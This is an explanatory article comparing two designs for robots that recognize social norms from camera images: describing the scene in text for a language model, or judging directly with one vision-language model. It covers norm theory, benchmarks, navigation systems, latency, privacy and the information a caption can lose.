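# Recognizing social norms from robot vision: describing the scene in text first, or judging it with one multimodal model

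## What a robot must see to recognize a social norm

A social robot works among people. It might clear tables in a cafeteria, help in a nursing home or carry drinks around a lounge. It has to do its task in a way that those around it find acceptable. People rarely write down the rules for this, and which rules apply changes from room to room and sometimes from one minute to the next. So the robot has to work them out on the spot, largely from what its cameras show.

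Researchers have tried two main designs. In one, a vision model describes the scene in words and a language model judges from the description. In the other, a single model judges directly from the images. The choice affects which details of a scene can influence the judgment, how often the judgment matches what people would say, and how much of the reasoning a person can check.

### What counts as a norm

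*The Psychology of Normative Cognition* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2020) defines norms as a community's rules about which behavior is appropriate, permitted, required or forbidden in a given situation. Most are informal. Some forbid theft, while others govern everyday matters such as how close to stand to someone during a conversation and how loudly to talk. A robot encounters this second kind all day.

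*Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence* (Malle, Bello and Scheutz, 2019) defines a norm as an instruction to do, or not to do, some action in some context, provided that enough people in the community follow it and demand that others follow it too. Queuing for coffee is a norm because people do it and demand it of each other. Putting milk in coffee is only a widespread preference, because nobody demands it of anyone else. The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri makes a similar distinction in terms of beliefs. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) summarizes it, people prefer to conform to a norm when they expect others to conform (an empirical expectation) and think others believe that one ought to conform (a normative expectation).

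A robot's camera shows only what people do. The robot can rarely see that people would object to someone breaking a norm until someone breaks it. It needs another source for that knowledge, and language models are attractive partly because people have written a great deal about how they expect each other to behave.

Norms can prescribe, prohibit or permit an action. Prescriptions range in strength from "suggested" to "required", and prohibitions from "frowned upon" to "forbidden". Malle and colleagues write a norm as D(A, C), where A is an action, C is a context, and D ranges from 0 (prohibited) through 0.5 (optional) to 1 (prescribed). Norms depend heavily on context. When Malle and colleagues asked people which prescriptions hold in everyday scenes such as a boardroom or a jogging path, 95% of the norms people named applied to only one scene.

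Norm recognition means telling from a perceived situation which shared expectations about behavior apply and which actions they permit, require or rule out. It is narrower than good conduct, since a robot can recognize a norm and still break it. In *Social Norm Reasoning in Multimodal Language Models*, Chowdhury, Debnath and Savarimuthu (2026) say that a norm-capable agent should also notice when someone complies with a norm or violates it, and decide, given the consequences, whether to follow the norm itself.

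### Norms that context can overturn

Reading a book is usually fine, for example on a sofa next to a friend, but it is wrong while driving. *Reading Books is Great, But Not if You Are Driving!* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2023) uses these two cases to explain that norms are defeasible, meaning that context can strengthen, weaken or overturn them. The difference between the cases is visible in the scene, but people usually don't say it aloud, so a system given only the words "reading a book" can only apply the default judgment that reading is fine.

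Han and colleagues collected about 2,200 pairs of an image and an action, and asked five people to judge each action as acceptable, wrong or impossible to perform. The annotators disagreed on roughly half of the pairs. One thought reading at a concert was rude, while others thought it was fine or doubted that anyone could do it there. For many scenes, then, a robot has no single right answer to find. It can at best match a range of opinions, which in this dataset come from English speakers in Canada, the United Kingdom and the United States.

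### A scene in a lounge

Recognizing a social norm can depend on small visual details. In an invented example, a robot carrying drinks enters a lounge with instructions to offer them to everyone there. Two people are leaning toward each other and talking quietly. A third person's head is turned toward the robot, but she is looking at the door.

With the pair, the robot should hold back. It can wait a little way off with the tray in view and come closer when they pause or one of them glances over. It should not roll up between them or announce the drinks. The robot can tell this from their posture, the small gap between their heads, and the way they face each other. It has to rely on these visible signs because a camera does not pick up low voices.

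The third person is a harder case. Her head is turned toward the robot and its tray, which looks like an invitation, but her eyes are on the door. If she were looking at the robot too, it should go over and offer her a drink. She may be expecting someone or wanting to leave, but either way her attention is elsewhere. The robot could approach slowly, without crossing her line of sight, and wait until she looks at it before making the offer. It could also make the offer briefly and quietly and take silence as a no. Reasonable people might disagree about which is better, but few would think it right for the robot to stop in front of her and block her view of the door.

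If the pair instead sit back and look up at the robot, and the woman's eyes move from the door to the tray, the robot should serve all three without delay. Hanging back would now seem odd or even rude. An inventory of the scene would be unchanged, because the room, furniture, people and drinks are the same. A norm-relevant cue is a visible detail, such as posture or gaze, that changes which action is appropriate.

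### From seeing to judging

Getting from the camera image to the right action takes three steps. First, the robot has to perceive the scene, which here means detecting three people, where they are, how they sit, and which way their heads and eyes point. Next, it has to infer the situation from the scene, namely that two of them are having a private conversation and the third is probably waiting for something. Finally, it has to apply norms to that situation and rank them, since "offer everyone a drink" and "don't interrupt" conflict.

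Working out the situation is easy to overlook because people do it without noticing. Malle and colleagues list some of the features involved, including the place, the time of day, the kind of event, who is present in what role, and the robot's own role. They also describe two ways a robot might use such features. It could gather them until one context is the most likely, such as "people relaxing in a lounge", and then retrieve all the norms for that context. Or each feature could trigger its own norm without the robot identifying the context, so that two heads close together trigger "don't interrupt" and a tray of drinks triggers "offer them". For the lounge, the feature-by-feature method looks safer, because the label "lounge" fits both versions of the scene and would lead to the same behavior in each.

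*EGONORMIA* (Rezaei, Fu and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "physical social norms" for shared expectations about how to behave around others in a space everyone is using, and sorts these norms into seven categories. Safety covers bodily harm and stress. Privacy covers people's belongings, personal information and private spaces. Proxemics is the distance people expect others to keep. Politeness is behavior that shows respect. Cooperation is working toward a shared goal, such as lifting a heavy box together. Coordination, which includes proactivity, means adjusting one's movements in advance to fit with other people's. Communication, or legibility, means making one's intentions easy to read.

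One action can satisfy some of these categories of norm and violate others. In an example from Rezaei and colleagues, a hiker's partner is stuck in mud. Safety is a reason to keep away and cooperation is a reason to help, and the human validators endorsed getting to dry ground first. Malle and colleagues would settle such conflicts by strength of demand. When every available action breaks some norm, the agent should choose the one whose violations are least serious. In the lounge, interrupting a private conversation is more serious than leaving two people without a drink for a minute, which is a very minor violation.

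Rezaei and colleagues examined the reasoning that models wrote out on 100 tasks and attributed fewer than a quarter of the errors to misperception. Mostly, the models had applied a norm that made no sense in the situation or had prioritized the wrong norm. This evidence is somewhat weak, since a model's written reasoning may not match the process that produced its answer.

*NormAct* (Zhao, Song and colleagues, 2026), a newer test, avoids that problem by scoring actions. It has 550 simulated first-person scenes in which a model must plan an ordinary errand. The plan can reach the goal either by respecting a norm or by breaking it, and the instruction never mentions the norm. The eleven types of task include avoiding an interruption, giving way, and walking up to someone before talking to them. GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Pro reached the goal in 67.4% of trials and followed the norm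 in 24.7%. In 47.3% of all trials they failed to infer which norm applied, which was the most common failure. Compliance rose to 63.8% when the prompt stated the rule, so the models could mostly plan the polite action but had not recognized that the scene called for it.

Zhao and colleagues then tested one model, Gemini 3 Pro, with different kinds of help. It followed the norm in 21.6% of scenes with no help, and in only 24.5% when given five general norms retrieved from a large collection. A short human-written description of the relevant objects, their states and their positions raised this to 67.1%, even though it named no norm. These models seem to have enough general knowledge of norms, but they have trouble picking out, from everything in view, the few facts that bear on how to behave. This step comes after perceiving the scene and before applying a norm to it.

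This is weaker support for describing scenes in words than it may seem. The people who wrote the descriptions had already done the hard part by picking out the facts that mattered, and the model still had the image as well. The decisive facts were also fairly coarse, such as who owns an object or where a queue stands, whereas the direction of someone's eyes is a much finer detail.

### Two ways to join a camera to a language model

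A language model is a program that has learned to produce text from very large amounts of text. Such models let social robots hold open-ended conversations, as *Towards Multimodal Social Conversations with Robots* (2025) points out, but a model that takes only text misses everything that people convey visually. A vision-language model (VLM) takes images as well as text and writes text. According to *The World According to a Social Robot* (2026), it consists of a language model joined to a vision encoder, which converts an image into a form the language model can process. A VLM can tell a robot in ordinary sentences what is happening in front of it. A caption is any text that a vision model writes about an image or a clip, whether it is one sentence or several hundred words long.

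In a caption-then-reason pipeline, a VLM (the captioner) writes a caption of the image, and a language model (the reasoner) judges from the caption without receiving the image. In the lounge, the reasoner can take the woman's eyes into account only if the captioner mentioned them.

An end-to-end multimodal model is a single model, typically a VLM, that takes in the image or video and produces the judgment about norms. The woman's eyes can then affect the judgment without being described in text, so there may be no record of their effect for a person to check.

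Both designs are common. *The Social Gaze of LLMs* (Liu, Rabbani and colleagues, 2025) reviews 176 publications on systems that use language models to interpret human behavior, in robots and elsewhere. In 77 of them the central language model received only text, and in 72 it received text and still images. Test results are mixed. The pipeline did better in experiments by Han and colleagues (2023), while models that saw the video did better in experiments by Rezaei and colleagues (2025). About 62% of the publications in the review dealt with verbal cues, but only about 22% dealt with faces or gaze, which the lounge robot would have to read.

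## How each design turns a scene into a judgment

Suppose the robot has just rolled into the lounge with its tray. The pair is talking and the woman is watching the door. The robot has to judge whether to offer drinks to everyone at once, wait, or approach one person and leave the others alone.

### The lounge in a caption-then-reason pipeline

A camera can deliver 30 images a second, far more than a captioner can describe, so a program first has to choose frames. The simplest method is to take one at fixed intervals. In *The World According to a Social Robot*, Thomas Sievers had the humanoid robot Pepper take a picture every four seconds, an interval he picked arbitrarily as a compromise between getting fresh images and saving resources. Pepper's pictures went straight to a VLM, but a pipeline also needs a way to choose frames. With a four-second interval, the woman in the lounge could glance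 at the tray and back at the door between two pictures, and the robot would miss it. *Towards Multimodal Social Conversations with Robots* suggests picking frames by relevant movement, since some social cues are very brief.

A developer who wants norm-relevant cues in the caption has to ask for them in the captioner's prompt, because a bare request to describe the image will probably produce an inventory of furniture and people. *GreenWAM* (2026), which trains a model for robots, uses a much more detailed prompt. Its captioner describes short clips of robots at work by filling in a form, including entries for the location, orientation, pose, action and changes of state of any person in view. The instructions forbid hedging, remarks about the camera, and details of contact that the view is too coarse to show. If a phrase breaks a rule, the program sends it back for rewriting up to twice, then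 starts the clip over if the phrase still fails.

These captions are training data and aren't used to judge norms, but a lounge robot could use the same kind of form. The ban on hedging would help in some ways there, but it could also rule out the most accurate description available, such as "she seems to be looking at the door."

With a prompt like this, the captioner might produce the caption below. Both the caption and the verdict further down are invented examples.

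> Three people are in a lounge with a sofa, an armchair and a low table. Two sit on the sofa, leaning toward each other with their heads close together, and both appear to be talking. A woman sits in the armchair, about two meters from the robot. Her head is turned toward the robot, but she is looking past it at the door. No one has a drink.

A program then pastes the caption into the reasoner's prompt. The prompt also contains the robot's task (offer everyone a drink) and usually a list of candidate actions. In the lounge, the list might include offering drinks to the pair now, waiting near the sofa with the tray in view, approaching the woman slowly, and leaving the room. The developer can also add norms, such as "do not interrupt a private conversation". Zhao and colleagues found that stating the rule in the prompt made the judgment much easier, but it also means the developer has done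 part of the norm recognition in advance.

The reasoner might answer:

> Wait near the sofa with the tray in view, because the two people there seem to be having a private conversation. Approach the woman slowly, without blocking her view of the door, and offer her a drink if she looks at the robot.

A last piece of software matches this verdict to movements that the robot can carry out.

In the text-first design, the captioner takes an image I and a prompt p and writes a caption c = V(I, p). The reasoner takes that caption and a question q and returns a verdict y = R(c, q). Because the reasoner does not receive the image, it has no basis for treating two scenes differently if the captioner writes the same caption for both.

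### Why the pipeline was attractive in 2022

The best-known early statement of this design is *Socratic Models* (Zeng, Attarian and colleagues, 2022), which proposed connecting separately trained models by having them exchange information in ordinary language. The approach is named after Socrates' method of question and answer. It covers any network of models and other software connected by text, and the models can pass text back and forth several times. A caption-then-reason pipeline is the simplest case, and some later papers call this pipeline a Socratic model.

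CLIP, the vision model in several of their systems, could only score how well a text matched an image. Zeng and colleagues therefore gave it long lists of places, objects and image types, along with phrases for the number of people, and inserted the best-scoring entries into a template. GPT-3, a language model that accepted only text, turned the filled-in template into several candidate captions, and CLIP picked the one that best matched the image. For the lounge, CLIP might have picked "three people", "living room" and "sofa", and GPT-3 would have made a pleasant sentence out of them. Zeng and colleagues acknowledged that their captioning system often missed facial expressions and the spatial relationships between objects.

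For video, they captioned selected moments, put the captions into a timestamped log, and had the language model answer questions about the log. For example, the model could look up when the wearer of the camera had last drunk coffee. This turned video understanding into reading comprehension, which language models were already good at. They also built a robot example, with no people in the scene and no norms to follow. An object detector listed the blocks and bowls on a simulated table, a language model broke a person's instruction into steps, and a separate control program moved a simulated arm.

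Developers had good reasons to build systems this way at the time. Vision models had learned mostly from images and their captions, while language models had also learned from novels, test questions and much else. A language model could add general knowledge that the vision model lacked, but a text-only model needed the image described in text. The models also didn't have to be trained together. Fine-tuning, meaning further training of an existing model on examples of a particular task, was very expensive for models with more than 100 billion parameters, and Zeng and colleagues worried that it would make a model less reliable on unfamiliar material. Because the models were connected through text, a developer could build a new application by writing prompts and could replace one model with another.

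Without task-specific training, the system captioned photographs less accurately than a trained one. On 100 photographs from a standard collection, it scored 44.5 on CIDEr, a measure of how closely a caption agrees with captions that people wrote. The best earlier system without task-specific training scored 18.0, while one trained on the collection's own captions scored 152.4. Part of the trained system's lead comes from style, since it learned how the collection's captions usually sound. Zeng and colleagues expected developers to prefer training where they had plenty of data.

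Part of the original case has weakened. A current VLM writes fluent captions and contains a capable language model, so a developer no longer needs a second model just for general knowledge. Training-free methods are still popular. In the review by Liu and colleagues, 137 of the 176 publications relied on prompting or similar run-time adjustments, and 82 fine-tuned or otherwise modified the model itself.

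### A pilot for hospital robots

A pipeline can also convert sound into text. In *Contextual Reasoning in Healthcare Social Robotics*, a 2025 pilot study by Pallonetto, D'Arco and Rossi, an audio captioning model called CoNeTTE describes the sounds in a five-second recording, such as alarms, footsteps or voices. The program puts this description before the question and sends both, along with the image, to Moondream, a small VLM that makes the judgment. The system is therefore a pipeline for sound only, because Moondream receives the image directly.

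Pallonetto and colleagues first tested it on 2,996 pairs of aerial photographs and recordings. The task was to name the kind of place, such as a beach, a harbor or a forest. Accuracy rose from 69.04% with the image alone to 81.09% with the sound caption. A short text from another model can help when two places look alike but sound different.

The hospital test went less well. It used 160 images of places such as waiting areas, patient rooms and corridors, many showing only part of the room. Moondream's accuracy was 35.95% without sound and 35.29% with it. Of four other model versions, only the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 became more accurate with sound, rising from 37.01% to 46.1%. Pallonetto and colleagues reasonably blamed the data. The images had no recordings, so they had generated artificial sounds from image captions and room-type labels assigned by hand. Even Gemma's improvement is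 hard to interpret, because the labels used to generate the sounds were close to the answers the model had to give.

Neither test used a robot, and naming a room is only a small step toward knowing how to behave in it. Still, the idea would suit the lounge, where a microphone might pick up low voices that the camera misses. The words "two people speaking quietly" would then support the reading that the conversation is private.

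### The lounge in an end-to-end model

An end-to-end model receives the lounge image and the question together. Its vision encoder divides the image into a grid of small squares and turns each square into a vector, a list of numbers that represents what the square shows and how it relates to the rest of the image. Often, a small network then converts these vectors into visual tokens, which have the same format that the language model uses for words. The model also turns the question into tokens and processes all the tokens as one sequence.

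In each of its many layers, the model updates the vector at each position with information from other positions, after computing how much weight to give each one. This mechanism, called attention, lets the word "woman" in the question draw on the squares that show her face, and the word "interrupt" draw on the squares that show the pair on the sofa.

The model writes its answer one token at a time. For each new token w_t it computes a probability that depends on everything before it:

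P(w_t | v_1, …, v_n, q, w_1, …, w_{t−1})

Here v_1 to v_n are the visual tokens, q is the question, and the w's are the tokens already written. The visual tokens stay in the expression however long the answer gets. Even if the model has written two sentences about the pair without mentioning the woman's eyes, it can still use the squares around her eyes when it reaches the advice about her. In a pipeline, the caption c replaces v_1 to v_n, and the reasoner can only go back to the caption. The formula shows what an end-to-end model can use, but the model may still ignore the eyes.

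A developer can also supply several images. *G2-Nav* (2026), a navigation system for a robot on a university campus, gives its VLM three frames taken one second apart, followed by the text prompt. The model marks where the robot can drive and gives each object a social score. Three frames would help in the lounge, where a single picture cannot show whether the woman is watching the door or has just glanced at it.

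### What "end-to-end" leaves open

An image loses detail before it reaches the language model. For example, an encoder that accepts a picture of 336 × 336 pixels and divides it into squares 14 pixels wide produces 24 × 24 = 576 visual tokens. If the woman's face takes up a twentieth of the picture's width, it is about 17 pixels across, a little more than one square, and each of her eyes is three or four pixels wide. The direction of her gaze may be lost before any reasoning starts. Larger pictures and close-ups of part of the scene reduce this problem, but the extra tokens take more time and memory.

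An end-to-end model may also write a description before it judges. *Social-LLaVA* (2025) is a VLM fine-tuned on 40,000 questions and answers about 2,000 encounters between people and robots. These cover perception, prediction, step-by-step reasoning, action and explanation, so the model learns to describe what it sees as well as say what to do. Its output can look just like a pipeline's, but it still has the visual tokens when it judges, so its judgment may rest on something the description left out.

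Here, "end-to-end" covers only the path from the image to the judgment, not the control of the robot. In robotics, the term often refers to a single network that goes from camera images to motor commands. *Vision-Language Models for Deployable Social Robot Navigation* (Cai, Yamasaki and Xiao, 2026) surveys how developers connect VLMs to the rest of a robot. In some systems, the VLM chooses among paths that a planner has already found safe, or scores possible movements. In others, it adds meaning to a map, or issues high-level commands for a faster program to execute. In the survey's scheme, ordinary control software remains responsible for safety and for carrying out the movement.

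### Two robots that judge from the image

VLM-Social-Nav, a 2024 system, was an early example. *Socially Aware Robot Navigation through Scoring Using Vision-Language Models*, by Song, Liang and colleagues, describes running it on a small wheeled robot. A fast object detector checks the camera feed for people, gestures and doors. When one appears, the system sends GPT-4V, OpenAI's VLM at the time, the current image, the robot's speed and heading, and some rules of walking etiquette, such as passing people on the right and not obstructing their path. GPT-4V must answer in a fixed format with a direction and a change of speed, for example to move right and slow down.

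The answer does not steer the robot directly. The system translates it into a forward speed v_h and a turning rate ω_h, and the planner looks for the movement with the lowest total cost:

C = α·C_goal + β·C_obstacle + γ·C_social

C_social = w_l·|v − v_h| + w_a·|ω − ω_h|

The first two terms of C favor movement toward the goal and penalize collisions. The social term grows as the robot's actual speed v and turning rate ω move away from what the VLM suggested. The weights α, β, γ and the two w's set how much each part counts. The robot can therefore depart from the VLM's suggestion, for instance when following it would lead into a wall.

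Song and colleagues tested the system in four indoor situations: meeting a person head-on, meeting someone who signals the robot to stop, crossing paths at an intersection, and sharing a narrow doorway. It succeeded every time. Without the social term, the same planner did almost as well in three of the situations, but it failed every time the person signaled it to stop and had more collisions in all four. The VLM therefore helped most clearly when the robot had to understand what a person meant. However, the prompt had already stated the etiquette, and a raised hand is a much larger visual cue than a person's eyes.

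*From Obstacles to Etiquette* (Fang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) leaves more of the norm recognition to the model. The system, which runs on a four-legged Spot robot, detects the people nearby, predicts how they will move over the next 2.4 seconds, and computes three to six paths that avoid collisions. It then draws the numbered paths on the camera image and has a VLM choose one. The VLM describes each path in one sentence, then gives its choice, then a reason.

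GPT-4o made good choices but took too long, so Fang and colleagues had it label 4,851 images from an existing set of robot recordings and trained a smaller, 7-billion-parameter VLM to imitate it. They asked GPT-4o to find the path that best follows "common social conventions that most people obey daily" and to check whether the robot would interrupt anyone, but didn't give it a list of rules.

In the lounge, such a system could draw one path close to the sofa, another across the woman's view of the door, and a third around the back of her armchair. In a similar situation, one of four tested, one person was photographing another, and the robot was supposed to stay out of the line between them. In the other three, it had to keep away from someone on a ladder, avoid passing between two people who were walking and talking, and not cut into a queue. The robot reached its goal without entering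 any of the areas it was supposed to avoid.

Fang and colleagues also ran their own version of VLM-Social-Nav. It did about as well near the ladder, but it failed to reach the goal within 90 seconds with the walking pair and at the queue, and at one point it blocked a pedestrian by stopping and turning in front of them. Each method had only three runs per situation, with people standing or walking as instructed, so the results mainly show that the approach can work.

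A further test suggests why the results differed. VLM-Social-Nav chooses only the next movement, while the newer system compares whole paths. When Fang and colleagues showed their model only the first 1.2 meters of the paths, it chose the same direction as VLM-Social-Nav in 33 of 37 cases. The two systems apparently interpreted the scenes similarly and differed mainly in the options they had to choose from. The available options would also limit a pipeline, since its reasoner can pick a polite action only if the list contains one.

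The newer system has weaknesses that matter in a lounge. Its VLM receives only the current frame, so it can miss the part of a queue outside the picture. Fang and colleagues also report that the system can misjudge which norm takes priority when several activities happen at once.

### The case for vision-language models in social robots

Besides moving politely around people, social robots talk with them. In *Towards Multimodal Social Conversations with Robots*, Ruben Janssens and Tony Belpaeme argue that VLMs are a promising way to give robots the visual side of conversation. A robot needs to see whom it is talking to, since people speak differently to a child than to an older adult. It also needs to notice signs of what the other person feels and whether they are following the conversation, and to understand the surroundings well enough to refer to them.

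Programs have long recognized facial expressions, poses and gestures, but they only sort what they see into basic categories. Suppose the lounge robot had a detector that reported only whether a person was facing it. The detector would report "yes" for the woman, and the robot would drive up and offer her a drink. A VLM isn't limited to fixed categories. It may register that her head and eyes point in different directions, and it can draw on general knowledge about why people watch doors. Janssens and Belpaeme add that newer models accept sharper images and more of them at once.

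Janssens and Belpaeme's paper is a position paper without an experiment, and they present the idea as something to test. They concede that VLMs were not trained from the viewpoint of a robot in a conversation. Their argument supports using a VLM for the robot's vision, which both designs do, so it does not settle which design is better. The system they sketch combines a VLM with a separate language model.

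### Response time

According to Janssens and Belpaeme, a robot in a spoken conversation should generally reply within a second. Even a single model call can take longer. Sievers measured Pepper's average response time with GPT-4o mini as 1.58 seconds for text alone and 3.20 seconds with an image. With Mistral's models, the averages were 1.28 seconds for text and 1.68 seconds with an image, but he used a different model for each type of input. These averages are rough because each covers 12 to 17 replies and the questions varied between runs.

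*The World According to a Social Robot* did not test a pipeline, because the text-only model received no caption. Adding the GPT-4o mini times gives an estimate of about 3.2 + 1.6 = 4.8 seconds for a robot to caption an image and then reason about it. The real delay would probably be longer, because a detailed caption takes longer to write than Pepper's brief remarks. The robot can avoid some of this delay by captioning in the background, so that only the reasoner has to run when it needs a decision, but the judgment then applies to the lounge as it was a few seconds earlier.

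Moving robots have a tighter time limit. Cai and colleagues report that VLMs take from a few hundred milliseconds to several seconds to respond, while a robot moving among people should update its movements at least about ten times a second. One small model they describe makes about 1.5 decisions a second. Developers therefore run two loops side by side. In *LISN* (2025), whose VLM takes at least several seconds, a slow loop adjusts the settings of a fast controller that steers the robot in the meantime. The system by Fang and colleagues keeps computing new paths while the VLM is processing, then follows the one closest to the path the VLM picked.

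The delay does less harm than one might expect, at least for navigation. *G2-Nav* tested this on recordings by delaying the VLM's answers to imitate slower responses. With a four-second delay, the same as on the working robot, the system kept 81% to 82% of the VLM's benefit. People and furniture on a campus mostly keep the same social meaning for four seconds. In the lounge, a four-second delay is short enough to decide to wait near the sofa, since the conversation will probably still be going on. But it is too long to notice that the woman has looked at the tray, because by then she may be watching the door again.

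### Hardware, money and exchanging parts

Published prices are rare and soon out of date. In 2022, Zeng and colleagues paid about $1.50 per image to caption 100 images, partly because GPT-3 wrote 20 candidate captions for each. Their pipeline had no training costs. Fang and colleagues needed two H100s, which are expensive data center processors, to train their model, and another to run it.

Processing images on a robot's own hardware usually takes more computing power than reasoning in text. *A Conversational Framework for Human-Robot Collaborative Manipulation with Distributed Generative AI models* (2026) describes a robot that runs separate language and vision models locally. The language model has 8 billion parameters and fits on a compact computer designed for robots. The vision model has 32 billion and runs on a workstation with a large graphics card. A pipeline's captioner is also a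 vision model, so a pipeline saves hardware only if a small captioner is good enough, and small captioners are the most likely to miss a detail like the woman's eyes.

Parts are easier to replace in a pipeline. In the robot just described, a settings file lists the two models, so a developer can replace either one without changing the program. A team could install a better captioner and keep a reasoner whose judgments it already trusts. Replacing an end-to-end model changes both how the robot interprets a scene and how it judges it. If a developer has fine-tuned the model, as Fang and colleagues did, the replacement also needs training.

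Even so, models are not quite interchangeable. Sievers had to move the instruction about the image to a different part of the prompt to get GPT-4o mini to take the image into account properly. A new captioner may describe people in different terms or leave out things the old one mentioned, and this can change the reasoner's verdicts even if the reasoner is unchanged.

### What leaves the robot

Many robots send their data to a model on a distant server. In an end-to-end design, this normally means sending whole images, which in a nursing home lounge would include many faces and a lot of private text. In *Query-Guided Visual Minimization for Selective Disclosure to Cloud VLMs*, Zaree, Katevas and colleagues (2026) measured how much private information whole images expose beyond what the model needs to answer a question. From unprotected images, they could re-identify 98.9% of the faces and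 recover 80.2% of the private text.

A pipeline can caption images on the robot and send only the text, so the images never leave the robot. *On-Device Generative AI for GDPR-Compliant Visual Monitoring* (2026) describes a system that goes further and runs the language model on the same small computer as the camera software. The system deletes each frame as soon as an object detector has processed it, and gives the language model only labels and event types. This protects people's privacy very well, but it would reduce the lounge scene to little more than "three people".

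A more detailed caption is more useful, but it also reveals more private information, such as a resident's wristband or medication. In *Privacy Preserving Semantic Communications in Wireless Edge Networks with Vision Language Models* (2026), devices caption their own images and encrypt the text before sending it to a server.

An end-to-end design can hide parts of the image before sending it. Zaree and colleagues built a local program that blacks out whatever the question does not require, after which only 4.5% of faces could be re-identified. This method suits questions about norms poorly, because a small language model uses only the question's wording to determine whether faces are needed. "Should I offer drinks now?" does not mention faces, so the program might well black out the woman's eyes. *Real-Time Privacy Preservation for Robot Visual Perception* (2025) describes an indoor robot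 that hides laptops, medication and people in its live camera feed. Such a robot can still navigate a room, but it cannot determine from the hidden figures whether two people are having a private conversation.

A developer can also choose where the model runs. Sievers used Mistral's models partly because the company hosts them in Europe, which makes it easier to comply with European data protection rules in schools and care facilities. Under either design, running the VLM on the robot keeps all images there, if the robot has enough memory. Zaree and colleagues estimate that even a model with 3 billion parameters needs about 6 gigabytes for its weights at the usual 16-bit precision, although lower precision reduces this.

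## What a caption leaves out

Information theory, the mathematics of how much one quantity reveals about another, sets an exact limit on how much information a caption can give the reasoner in a pipeline. How much real captions lose has to be measured by experiment, and it depends heavily on which model writes the caption and what someone later wants to know.

### The limit on available information

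Let X be the image, C the caption, and Y the correct judgment, such as "offer the woman a drink now" or "wait". (From here on the image is X, because I is the usual symbol for mutual information.) The mutual information I(Y;X) is the amount, in bits, by which seeing the image reduces uncertainty about the correct judgment:

I(Y;X) = H(Y) − H(Y|X)

H(Y) is the uncertainty before anyone sees the image, and H(Y|X) is the average uncertainty that remains afterward. I(Y;C) is the corresponding reduction from reading the caption. If the captioner writes C from X alone, then

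I(Y;C) ≤ I(Y;X)

This is the data processing inequality. The two sides are equal only if the caption keeps all the information in the image about Y. For example, a caption can leave out the color of the sofa without losing any of that information, as long as the color is irrelevant to who should get a drink.

The proof is short. The information that image and caption together carry about Y can be split in two ways:

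I(Y;X,C) = I(Y;X) + I(Y;C|X) = I(Y;C) + I(Y;X|C)

The term I(Y;C|X) is the information about Y that the caption adds to the image. It is zero because the captioner had no other source of information about this scene. That leaves I(Y;X) = I(Y;C) + I(Y;X|C). The last term is the information about Y that is lost when the caption replaces the image, and it can't be negative.

Suppose in half of all scenes like the one in the lounge, the woman is looking at the tray and the robot should offer her a drink. In the other half, she is looking at the door and the robot should wait. If the image always shows where she is looking, I(Y;X) is 1 bit. If the caption is "a woman sits in an armchair with her head turned toward the robot" in both cases, I(Y;C) is 0, and no reasoner can be right more than half the time on average. If the caption instead gives the direction of her gaze and is right nine times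 out of ten, I(Y;C) is about 0.53 bits, and the best possible reasoner is right 90% of the time.

The reasoner's general knowledge of politeness cannot fill in what the caption leaves out, such as where this woman is looking, because that knowledge is the same in every scene. Adding a microphone could overcome this limit in a sense, because the captioner would no longer be working from the image alone. Hedged wording in the caption also helps, because it preserves any uncertainty in the image that a flat statement would drop.

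The inequality concerns the information available to a model, which a real model may not use well. An ideal judge would do at least as well with the image as with the caption, since it could write the caption itself and judge from that. But a real VLM may fail to use the woman's eyes even when they are clearly visible in the image. A language model given the text "she is looking at the door" may then give the better answer, even though its input contains less information.

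The same inequality applies to end-to-end models. They compute their visual tokens from the image, so the tokens can't carry more about Y than the image does. If one VLM both writes the captions and judges end to end, and it processes the image the same way each time, its captions can't carry more about Y than its visual tokens do. But if the two designs use different vision models, the inequality doesn't determine whether the caption or the tokens carry more. A caption from a model that accepts sharp close-ups could easily contain more about the woman's eyes than the visual tokens of a small model that shrinks every picture.

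### Captions written before the question

A captioner could make a huge number of true statements about a picture of the lounge, describing the lamp, the carpet, the people's clothes or the distance between the chairs. If it isn't given the question, it has to choose among them without knowing which are relevant. The robot needs to know where the woman is looking to decide whether to offer her a drink, but not to find an empty seat. Captioners also learn partly from descriptions written by people, who mostly name the main objects and what is going on, so "three people relaxing in a lounge" counts as a good caption.

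Captioning is easier for a robot with a fixed job. If the robot serves drinks, its developer can ask the captioner to describe gaze and posture. But the caption may still leave out cues the developer didn't think of, such as a phone held to the ear, closed eyes, or a full glass on the floor behind the chair, and any of these might determine whether the robot should offer the next guest a drink. Letting the reasoner send questions back to the captioner would help but take more time.

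Agrawal, Lu and colleagues (2015), in *VQA*, measured how much a general caption leaves out. They collected questions about ordinary photographs and asked people to answer them. People got 40.81% right with only the question, 57.47% with a caption written by another person, and 83.30% with the photograph. The caption therefore made up about two fifths of the difference between having only the question and seeing the photograph. On questions with a number as the answer, it made up only about a quarter.

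The photographs' captions were single sentences, so a modern caption of several hundred words should do much better. The questions were also unusually hard to answer from a caption, because their writers were told to stump an imaginary robot that could already recognize objects, scenes, expressions and poses. This steered them away from the obvious content of the picture. But Agrawal and colleagues also found that the nouns, verbs and adjectives in the captions differed significantly from those in the questions and answers. This difference has little to do with length, because people describing a picture mention somewhat different things from people asking about it.

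### Omitted, missed and invented details

A caption can omit the woman's gaze for two reasons. The captioning model may have detected where she is looking but left it out, in which case it would answer "at the door" if asked directly. Or it may never have extracted her gaze from the image, perhaps because her eyes are only a few pixels wide, and then its answer would be a guess. A caption can also include false details, such as saying that she is smiling at the robot when she isn't.

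When a caption omits a detail that the vision model extracted, a better prompt may recover it, and an end-to-end model could have used it without writing it down. If the vision model never extracted the detail, an end-to-end model with the same encoder would lose it too, so that kind of omission isn't a reason to choose the end-to-end design over captions.

Invented details may do the most harm in the lounge. If the caption leaves out the woman's gaze, the reasoner can still choose the cautious option, though it may instead assume the usual case and go ahead. But an invented detail such as "she is smiling at the robot" gives it a good reason to drive up and offer her a drink.

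*Read Before You Use* (Kim, Min and Jung, 2026) includes some captions that omit the detail a later question asked for. One photograph shows a whiteboard with several dates crossed out, the clue that the plan on it was still changing. The caption from GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, did not mention the crossed-out dates. The caption from Qwen3-VL-4B, a VLM with 4 billion parameters, listed dates but not that they were crossed out, so a language model reading it would probably treat them as still valid. Similarly, a caption of the lounge may mention the woman and the direction of her head but not her eyes.

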